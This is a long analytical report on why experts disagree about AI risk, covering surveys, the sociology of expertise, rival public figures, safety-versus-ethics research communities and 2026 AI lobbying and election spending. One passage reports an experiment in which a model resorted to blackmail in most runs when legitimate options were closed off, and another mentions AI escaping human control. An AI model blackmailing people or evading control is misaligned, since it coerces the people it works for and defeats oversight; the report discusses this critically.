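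The public expects weaker AI and fewer disasters than experts do, but still sees less benefit, so its worry does not come simply from absorbing experts' expectations. Part of the difference is over how AI will affect people's own abilities. In the spring survey, 58% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. But about two thirds of each group thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

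Experts can seem to contradict one another when headlines leave out how each survey defined a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic in that survey. The institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year, even with rapid progress, but its survey defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

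Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that someone outside the field can't make much use of such numbers. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He is right that there is no consensus to defer to. The figures are still somewhat useful, since about three quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, which is high for an outcome as bad as extinction.

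Expert estimates of catastrophic risk carry much less information than forecast dates about whether AI has recently become more capable. Portfolio notes that the risk of catastrophe is the most quoted number from AI Impacts' surveys, and that it moved far less than the date for human-level AI. A listener who hears that an expert puts the risk at 20% learns mainly which camp the expert belongs to, and would probably have heard a similar number from the same expert two years earlier. The listener would have learned more about the technology from hearing that researchers had moved their forecast for human-level AI from 2060 to 2047.

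Even that news can be out of date by the time readers hear it. In the autumn of 2026, readers who learned of the fourth survey were getting researchers' views from December 2024. The best ECI score was about 137 then and had risen to 162.5 by June 2026.

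## Who is treated as an authority on the future of AI

When one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0% and another at almost 100%, people have to decide whom to believe before they can use either number. They can easily judge weather forecasters by checking forecasts the next day and can stop listening to those who keep getting it wrong, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to judge the forecaster this way.

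Patients can't judge a treatment in advance, but a medical board has examined their doctor and can withdraw the doctor's licence. No equivalent board exists for people who predict the future of AI, and it isn't clear which profession would run one. Computer scientists study how AI systems learn, but whether a company would release a dangerous system is a question about business, and whether a government would stop it is a question about politics.

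Suppose a catastrophe happens only if someone builds a system that could cause it, the system or its owner tries to, and nobody stops them in time. A computer scientist may have good reason to put the first at 90%. If the other two could each be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the probability of all three is between about 1% and 73%. So someone can know one part of the problem very well and still have little idea how likely a catastrophe is. Grba (2025, *Insidious Imaginaries*) thinks the vagueness of the field's basic concepts and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI have encouraged AI researchers to make bold predictions since the early days.

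Would-be authorities on the future of AI have to argue for their own standing as well as their forecasts. Sociologists have studied how scientists do this in other fields, and ideas from that research help make sense of the arguments about AI.

### Where experts draw the line

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) for the arguments people use to separate real experts from pretenders. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support for science. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he argued against clergymen, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against engineers and mechanics. Gieryn concluded that scientists move the boundary to suit their rival. They may want to extend their authority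 into new areas, shut out competitors or stop outsiders from interfering.

MacDonald's blog post *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* uses citation counts to identify who is an authority. Ten AI experts had answered that question on a website, and eight called the threat unlikely or extremely unlikely. MacDonald then listed how often other researchers had cited the experts. But citation counts measure influence on past research, which isn't the same as foresight. They would also support the opposite view just as well, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of extinction, are among the most cited computer scientists.

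Academic reviewers also choose which sources to include. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They chose papers from two journal databases because they expected these to have passed rigorous scrutiny, but they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their review is good evidence that the journal literature is weak, but it doesn't show whether the best arguments for existential risk are weak, since some of those may have appeared in the sources they excluded.

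None of this makes boundary work dishonest, because quacks exist and somebody has to point them out. Harry Collins and Robert Evans tried to do so more systematically in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by asking what a person can do. People with "contributory" expertise can do the work of a field, while those with "interactional" expertise can't, but have talked with its practitioners long enough to discuss it competently. Collins, a sociologist, had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. When physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a fellow physicist, they couldn't reliably tell which were his.

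This distinction is fair to people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute for safe advanced AI in 2000, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. He has never trained a leading AI model, but he could still understand such models well enough to reason about them. The distinction is less helpful in deciding who is an expert on superintelligence. Nobody has built or tried to control one, so nobody has contributory expertise in it. Engineers who build today's models have contributory expertise in a related subject, but how closely related it is is part of the dispute.

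### Networks, promises and distance

Gil Eyal, another sociologist, argues in *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013) that we should study expertise separately from the experts who claim it. In his account, the rise in autism diagnoses in the United States was the work not of psychiatrists alone but also of parents, therapists and researchers, who together developed new ways to recognise and treat autism after large institutions for disabled children began to close. Their expertise lay in the whole network of people, methods, concepts and places.

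Eyal's idea fits the way warnings about superintelligence have reached the British parliament. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records that a member of the House of Lords opened a debate on the subject in January 2026 by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support. Campaigners report in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed their statement by the following month. A politician who has never studied machine learning can speak confidently about it because scientists have signed statements and campaign staff have turned them into briefings. Nearly all lawmakers work this way, so it would be unfair to dismiss the politician as a layman. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone in the network would notice and correct a mistake.

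The central idea of *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is that experts' forecasts can also change what happens. A promising forecast attracts money, staff and political support, which can help it come true. The person who makes it is therefore also seeking those resources.

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in the UK, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019. The specialists complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate their own promises slightly to win funding. They had reason to worry about exaggerating too much, because investors had lost faith in AI twice before, in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Listeners should therefore allow for some exaggeration even from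 people with contributory expertise.

Confidence may also depend on how close people are to the work. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers and officials behind nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew the shortcuts and assumptions involved. People who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures had far fewer doubts. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or preferred bombers had the most. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among the middle group the "certainty trough", though he only sketched it roughly and did not measure it.

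In AI, the people in the trough would be managers, investors and customers who rely on what researchers tell them. They could be too sure that AI will be wonderful or that it will be deadly, so the idea doesn't favour optimists or pessimists. It implies that certainty is a poor guide to who knows most.

### Famous outsiders, 2014 to 2018

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2018) is the most direct study of authority in the debate about AI risk. Galanos uses a chronology of public warnings between 2014 and 2018 to explain how AI came to be seen as a threat to human existence. Many of the warnings came from what Galanos calls "expanding experts", people who were undeniably experts in other fields but whose knowledge of AI was questionable. Galanos traces the influence of their press statements on government documents in the EU, the UK and the US, and finds that AI experts were largely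 absent from the debate. The paper's recommendations are that policymakers include AI experts and that researchers investigate the links between prestigious commentators and the new institutes that study future risks.

Several of the warnings came within a few months of each other. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three others wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be our worst mistake in history. That autumn the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned about AI in a series of speeches and interviews, and Hawking did so on the BBC on 2 December, according to the Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020). Galanos notes that Hawking later warned about it again at the opening of a Cambridge institute for the study of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had ties to that institute and to three others concerned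 with existential risk, one of which he founded and directed.

Some AI experts also took part. One of Hawking's co-authors was Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, but a University of Nottingham blog that describes the article credits the warnings to "Hawking and others" in its heading. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* answered the celebrities with a survey of the most cited living AI scientists. The scientists expected machines to match people in most professions at some point this century, but thought it very hard to predict when. Readers could find these views, but were probably more likely to remember Hawking's.

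The influence on governments is easiest to follow in Britain. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records the first hearing of an inquiry into robotics and AI. The chair began with Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and added that others considered general AI decades away. She put her first question to Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, who replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". The next question went to Stephen Muggleton, another AI professor. The transcript also lists written evidence from Bostrom's institute and three allied organisations, but none of the four people on the opening panel represented them.

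In its final report, the committee called for attention to bias, transparency and ways to verify that AI works as intended, but considered it too soon for sector-wide rules, according to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures to tackle challenges*. Two years later, a House of Lords committee went further in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), describing the real risks and opportunities as "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Musk's remark prompted the first question at the hearing, but neither committee adopted his view.

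Experts and outsiders also appeared together in July 2017, at a parliamentary meeting on long-term AI risk. The astronomer Martin Rees chaired it, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Two of the four speakers, Bostrom and Shahar Avin, came from institutes that study existential risk. The other two, Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, were computer scientists.

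Politicians in Brussels used Hawking's fame to support work they had already begun. In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that called for new rules on AI and robotics. Verhofstadt (2017), a Belgian member of that parliament, supported its proposal for a European agency to advise public officials. *Europe's chance to lead on robotics and AI*, a European politician's column in the Philippine Daily Inquirer, cites Hawking's observation that European policymakers had begun to legislate. That remark can't have prompted the resolution, since the work had already started, although his warnings in 2014 may have helped.

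These examples suggest that Galanos was right about who got attention but may have overstated the absence of experts, at least in the UK. Famous outsiders could put a question on the agenda, but they had less influence over what officials decided after hearing from specialists.

Hearing from specialists did not guarantee a good forecast either. None of the four people on the opening panel in 2016 was best known for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's leading models. Muggleton, whose research was on logic-based AI, complained that neural networks couldn't explain themselves. *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, by Galanos, describes a long rivalry between these two schools. Researchers on the logic-based or "symbolic" side remembered the earlier collapses in funding, criticised talk of existential threats and dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics.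 A committee that follows the advice to invite AI experts still has to choose among them. Jennings said in 2016 that general AI was "a really long time into the future". In the October 2026 poll, about a fifth of the AI researchers said that it already existed, although the poll defined it loosely.

### When the insiders joined in

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Later that month he and Bengio signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign organisation. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

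Nobody can question their knowledge of AI as Galanos questioned Hawking's and Musk's. Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech that September. In October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Policymakers now involve leading AI scientists, as Galanos had recommended, and those scientists have brought the existential warning with them. Galanos's original diagnosis therefore no longer explains why officials hear such warnings. The warnings also come from more than a few celebrities, since many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed see a substantial risk of extinction.

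But the diagnosis is still partly right. Hinton knows a great deal about how neural networks learn, but that doesn't make him an authority on how governments would react to a dangerous one. When he predicts the fate of humanity, he too goes beyond his expertise, though not as far as Hawking did. The same is true of his colleagues who predict that all will be well.

Galanos now gives Hinton a central role in how neural networks came to be almost synonymous with AI. Neural network researchers had once avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared unrealistic expectations, but they took it up again after their methods succeeded. In Galanos's account, Hinton helped to establish his school as the one that defines the field by returning to the label and commenting on existential risk. His warnings may well have had this effect, but that isn't evidence that he gave them for that purpose or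 that they are wrong.

### Prizes, access, records and resignations

A scientific prize is the easiest claim to authority for outsiders to recognise, but it does little to settle this dispute. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called warnings of doom "preposterously ridiculous", according to a press article republished by The Living Library. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize as well, but it was for physics and isn't evidence of whether he or LeCun is right about the future.

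Their reasons are easier to compare. Hinton points out that more intelligent beings are rarely under the control of less intelligent ones. LeCun replies that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that people and animals have. Both are arguing partly outside computer science, Hinton about power and LeCun about motives.

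Each side can also quote the other's mistakes. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists long after the five years had passed. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Hinton overestimated AI and LeCun underestimated it, so each error lends some support to the other's view of how fast AI improves. Neither error shows whether a much more capable AI would be dangerous.

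Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, bases his authority on his knowledge of the human mind and his independence from the AI companies. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. His critics treat the title as a failed forecast. Marcus replies that the faults he described, such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning, have persisted. Both sides can be right, because a "wall" could mean that scores stop rising or that certain faults never go away.

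Supporters treat Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as an authority because they think he has foresight, inside knowledge and sincerity. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated much about chatbots and about restrictions on computer chip exports. He then worked at OpenAI, where he could see things that outsiders couldn't. He resigned in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

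Sceptics can answer each of these points. If 200 people write detailed scenarios, a few will look impressive five years later through luck, and we only hear about those few. A fair record would count every forecast made by all 200. Inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly in a field where, on Epoch AI's figures, the lead changes several times a year. Someone who gives up a fortune for a belief may be sincere and still be mistaken.

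Even a properly measured forecasting record may not carry over to a new subject. The superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments that were mostly about other subjects, and they underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. That is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress less, but it doesn't make a worried expert with no forecasting record more trustworthy.

Timnit Gebru's authority rests partly on her distance from the industry where she began. In a study of commercial systems that guess people's gender from photographs, she and Joy Buolamwini found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Google hired her to work on the ethics of AI. Galanos recounts that it forced her out in 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the limits and harms of large language models. She then founded an independent research institute.

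Gebru had rejected the existential warnings several years earlier in a Facebook post, writing that she didn't fear machines taking over the world but was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community". At a leading AI conference in 2016, she had counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 participants. In her view, Hinton and LeCun belong to the same narrow group, and their quarrel leaves out the people AI is already harming.

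Critics like Gebru study systems already in use, so anyone can check their evidence. Their opponents reply that the faults of today's systems don't limit the harm later ones could do, and that people outside the companies can't examine the newest models. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee and now president of the messaging service Signal, said in the article republished by The Living Library that there was no more evidence for existential risk than in 1950. That claim is hard to defend if capability counts as evidence. A machine that can't hold a conversation can't escape human control by cunning, so there is at least one less reason to feel safe now that machines can hold one.

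People inside the companies have a stake in the technology, and people outside don't know the latest facts, so each side can discount the other by default. Someone who resigns avoids both objections for a while, as did Hinton, Kokotajlo and the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. But over time they know less about current models, and they may come to depend on a new audience that expects them to keep warning.

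### Safety and ethics

Gebru and Hinton represent two research communities that differ on what the main problem is. AI safety researchers concentrate on loss of control over powerful systems and on existential risk. AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms, such as biased decisions, and on who is responsible for them. The fields' names don't explain this division. Under a simple definition discussed by Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *What Is AI Safety?*, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, which would clearly include Gebru's study of photographs. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people in AI safety tend to think and talk about their field.

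Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise the main complaints that the AI safety and AI ethics communities have about each other. Ethics researchers say that unlikely future disasters draw talent, money and attention away from people who are suffering now. From an engineer's perspective, calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to build into a model. Both complaints are about whose problem deserves priority, so neither community can answer the other just by showing that its own problem is real.

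*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the AI safety community produces its experts. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, gets career advice from the same circles and ends up at an AI company. According to the paper, the community sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It grew quickly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it, and it survived his company's bankruptcy that year. The notes to the Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* are more critical, describing a community sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing.

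If many AI safety experts read the same forums and learned from the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their views are not fully independent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by leaving academia behind, the AI safety community shed some of academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

But the worry is older than the community and its forums and prize competitions. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable, a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Ahmed and colleagues also described only AI safety. AI ethics has its own conferences, founding texts and funders, and without a similar study of it we can't tell which of these traits are specific to AI safety and which are common to any young field.

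Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified them by whether they contained safety terms, ethics terms or both. Only 9.5% contained both. They also reported that 83.1% of co-authorships were within one community. About half would be expected by chance for two groups of these sizes.

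Among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 27% had published only on safety, 22% only on ethics and 51% on both. The headline figure of 83.1% appears to leave out every collaboration that involved someone who had published on both. The study gives 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and these combine to exactly 83.1% if only the two single-subject groups are counted. The result therefore describes how rarely researchers who publish only on safety work with those who publish only on ethics. The group that published on both may be smaller than it looks, however, because a single term from the other subject's list was enough to put someone in it.

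Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network rather than of the split.

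None of these figures measures hostility. Chemists mostly write papers with other chemists, and nobody concludes that they are fighting physicists for respect.

### Rivalry or honest disagreement

Status competition is rivalry over whose judgement people respect, rather than over money or policy. It doesn't require anyone to lie, because people easily believe things that raise their own standing. If it drives the debate about AI, we should see signs that honest disagreement wouldn't produce.

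Positions should follow camps even on logically unrelated questions, such as whether language models can reason and whether governments should slow down AI development. The evidence for this is mixed. Field's survey, described earlier, found two camps among AI experts. But Marcus, who thinks little of today's language models, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. LeCun and Whittaker both dismiss existential risk, although he was a senior figure at a big technology company and she is a prominent critic of such companies.

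If status competition shapes the debate, rivals should attack each other's standing as well as their arguments, and they do. Bareis and colleagues call Bostrom and another philosopher of existential risk, Toby Ord, "controversial academics" and speak of "strategic opportunism" among influential proponents. People on the other side call their critics ignorant of the technology. These remarks don't prove status competition, because listeners who can't follow the arguments need to know who is reliable. Double standards would be better evidence. For example, a critic who rejects Hinton's warnings because he is not an expert on society, but relies on LeCun's reassurances, is not applying a consistent rule about expertise.

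Finally, we would expect people who are losing an argument to change what counts as losing it. Critics often accuse AI sceptics of doing this when a new model passes a test that was supposed to be beyond it, but changing the test can be honest. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned from that result.

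### The argument over AGI

Much of the dispute about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived is about how to define it, which makes the dispute a weaker test of this report's question than it should be. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, uses a much stricter definition than the one used in the October 2026 poll of AI researchers. Two researchers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

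Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the AI textbook with Russell, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that leading models were already general, despite many flaws. They wrote that others were reluctant to agree because of healthy scepticism about the tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and fear of the economic consequences. Their opponents could reply that a Google executive has reason to think highly of the technology his company sells. Both explanations may be true, but they don't help to establish what the models can do.

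Public bets are more useful because they set the criteria in advance. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Musk that AI would not reach AGI by 2029. He listed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without errors, and said he would concede if AI managed three. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. These tasks included writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

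The second test concerned a different claim, and Brundage accepted its terms, though it is clearly harder and someone who suspects Marcus of protecting his reputation could count it as a moved goalpost. The first list remains on the record, so his response will be informative if AI manages three of the five tasks on it before 2030. The case for status competition will be much stronger if he disputes the result and much weaker if he concedes.

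No such test is possible with most public figures. One explanation for Hinton's change of mind in 2023 is that he saw how much better language models had become and revised his forecast. Another is that the warnings brought him a worldwide audience. If he had stayed calm, that could have been explained by the same theory, as an attempt to protect his life's work. A theory that fits whatever he does can't be tested on him. Concessions in general can't test it either if we count a refusal to concede as pride and a concession as a bid for a reputation for fairness.

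If experts disagree because they compete for public respect, they should disagree less in private or anonymous discussion, where they have less to gain from an audience. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project comes closest to testing this, because the participants argued for a research study instead of in public. The two groups still ended far apart, so most of their disagreement must have had some other source. A more direct test would be to show researchers the same forecast under different names and ask how plausible they find it. The difference in their ratings would measure how much they were judging the speaker's standing rather than the forecast.

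## Who gains from which account of AI risk

Experts gain respect when people believe them. Companies, investors, campaigners and governments can also gain money, votes or power, so each has reason to prefer some accounts of AI risk to others.

Having an interest in a claim, being selective about the facts and being insincere are three different things. An estate agent selling a house has an interest in what buyers believe because she earns a commission. She is selective if she praises the garden and keeps quiet about the damp, and insincere if she calls the roof sound while believing that it leaks. Her contract is enough to prove the interest, and a surveyor's report would show what she left out. To prove insincerity, we would need evidence of what she believed, such as a private message to a colleague.

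Lobbying and campaign filings make interests in AI easy to document. Selection is harder to document, and evidence of insincerity is rare. Commentators on all sides often show that someone stands to gain and then write as if they had shown that the person is lying.

### Danger as an advertisement

Critics often say that AI companies' warnings are marketing. A company that says its product could end humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which makes the product more attractive to customers and the company more valuable to investors. The charge requires only that the company profit from the warning, so it can be true even if the company believes what it says.

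Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary, accuses Anthropic of exploiting fear of AI through Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced that leading AI models had crossed a dangerous threshold, and offered 12 organisations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business, paid access to its model. The same page that carried the warning listed a price of $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). But a company that sincerely thought its model dangerous would also limit access, and would still have to pay for its computers. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which is generous for a company that was only exploiting fear, though free credits are also a common way to win customers.

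The charge fits warnings about jobs better. Birnbaum notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. Workers may take this as a threat, but employers may conclude that Anthropic's product can do the work of paid staff.

Warnings also carry risks for a company that ordinary advertising doesn't. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A company can advertise a model's power with test scores without prompting officials to intervene. Anyone who thinks the warnings are only marketing has to explain why a company would choose the riskier advertisement. Marketing also doesn't explain warnings from people who don't sell AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton since he left Google.

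Some of the selection happens after a company publishes its results. In one Anthropic experiment, a model resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Huxiu points out that the researchers had deliberately closed off every legitimate way for the model to reach its goal, that the rate in a normal setting was zero, and that nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. Anthropic may have guessed that the 96% figure would spread, but its report included these details, which headlines and short videos then left out.

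### Rules that shut out rivals

The other standard accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. Even an expensive rule can help a company if it burdens competitors more. Safety tests that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The larger company may therefore welcome the tests, and fear of AI makes lawmakers more likely to require them.

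David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

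Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic published a fuller reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to separate state laws, but AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, and supported California's SB 53.

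SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is a strong reply to Sacks, because a company that wanted to drive startups out of business with paperwork would not have asked lawmakers to exempt them. Anthropic also had to obey the law itself, since its annualized revenue was then $7 billion.

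Amodei's other argument, that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, is weaker. Anthropic could want many startups that buy access to its models to build apps, and still want few that compete with it by training their own.

The charge returned in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Twenty-five companies published a letter supporting these models, but Anthropic did not sign it. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* describes accusations that the company was quietly lobbying to restrict them in order to hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. According to Capital Brief, he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and a crackdown on "distillation", in which developers use a leading model to train a new one. He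 also wanted to keep advanced chips away from authoritarian states.

Capture is a more plausible motive here than in the case of SB 53. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too, but a crackdown on distillation would mostly protect companies that already have a leading model, and limits on chip exports would hurt Chinese rivals. But someone who sincerely believed that powerful models were dangerous would want the same three policies, so it is impossible to tell from the policies alone whether Anthropic is driven by its interests or its stated beliefs. Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control is slightly better evidence of belief, because Amodei says it cost the company significant revenue.

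Sacks also had a financial interest in AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, describe him as a billionaire AI investor, though they write for a think tank that opposed his policy of blocking state AI laws. Other investors disagreed with him. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that one of them, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, publicly defended Anthropic.

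### The money behind reassurance

Investors and executives can profit from playing down AI risk, just as others can from playing it up. Safety rules can delay products and raise costs, so someone who owns a large share of an AI company gains if voters think the danger is small, or that falling behind China is more dangerous. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, has written that developing the technology is "far from a risk that we should fear" and is a moral obligation. He may well believe this, and may have invested for that reason.

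Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the donors who gave $125 million to Leading the Future, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal regulation. Its main opponent is Public First, a network of groups that campaigns for stricter rules and shares its name with the firm that polled for Politico. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, the network's non-profit, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

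The table compares the two networks in the 2026 midterm elections, using figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Alex Bores, who appears in the last row, wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
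| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the winners it backed also don't share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In the Bores race, the side that spent almost twice as much lost.

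According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. That is not true of these two networks, but it is closer to the truth for wealthy individuals. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Some of those donations may have been unrelated to AI.

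The industry is itself split. Molly White, a researcher who criticises the technology industry, said the campaign "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", as quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). OpenAI's staff were also divided. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many employees protested.

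Campaign groups also try to change what people believe about AI. Build American AI, a non-profit funded by Leading the Future, claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them. These people had given their contact details in response to appeals to "beat China" and keep jobs in the United States, which does not show that they are activists. Transformer also criticised the opposing side for presenting its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

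Build American AI also paid social media influencers. The campaign began with cheerful posts about American AI and then moved on to warnings about China, according to an investigation by Wired magazine summarised in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that marketing agencies offered $5,000 per video. In one suggested script, the influencer says she has just learned how hard China is trying to overtake the United States, and that this might put her children's data at risk. OpenAI told Wired that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had not funded them.

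This script is unusually good evidence of insincerity. It gave an influencer the line "I just learned" for something she might have learned only from the script. She may have agreed with every claim about China, but the line would have misled her viewers about how she came to believe it.

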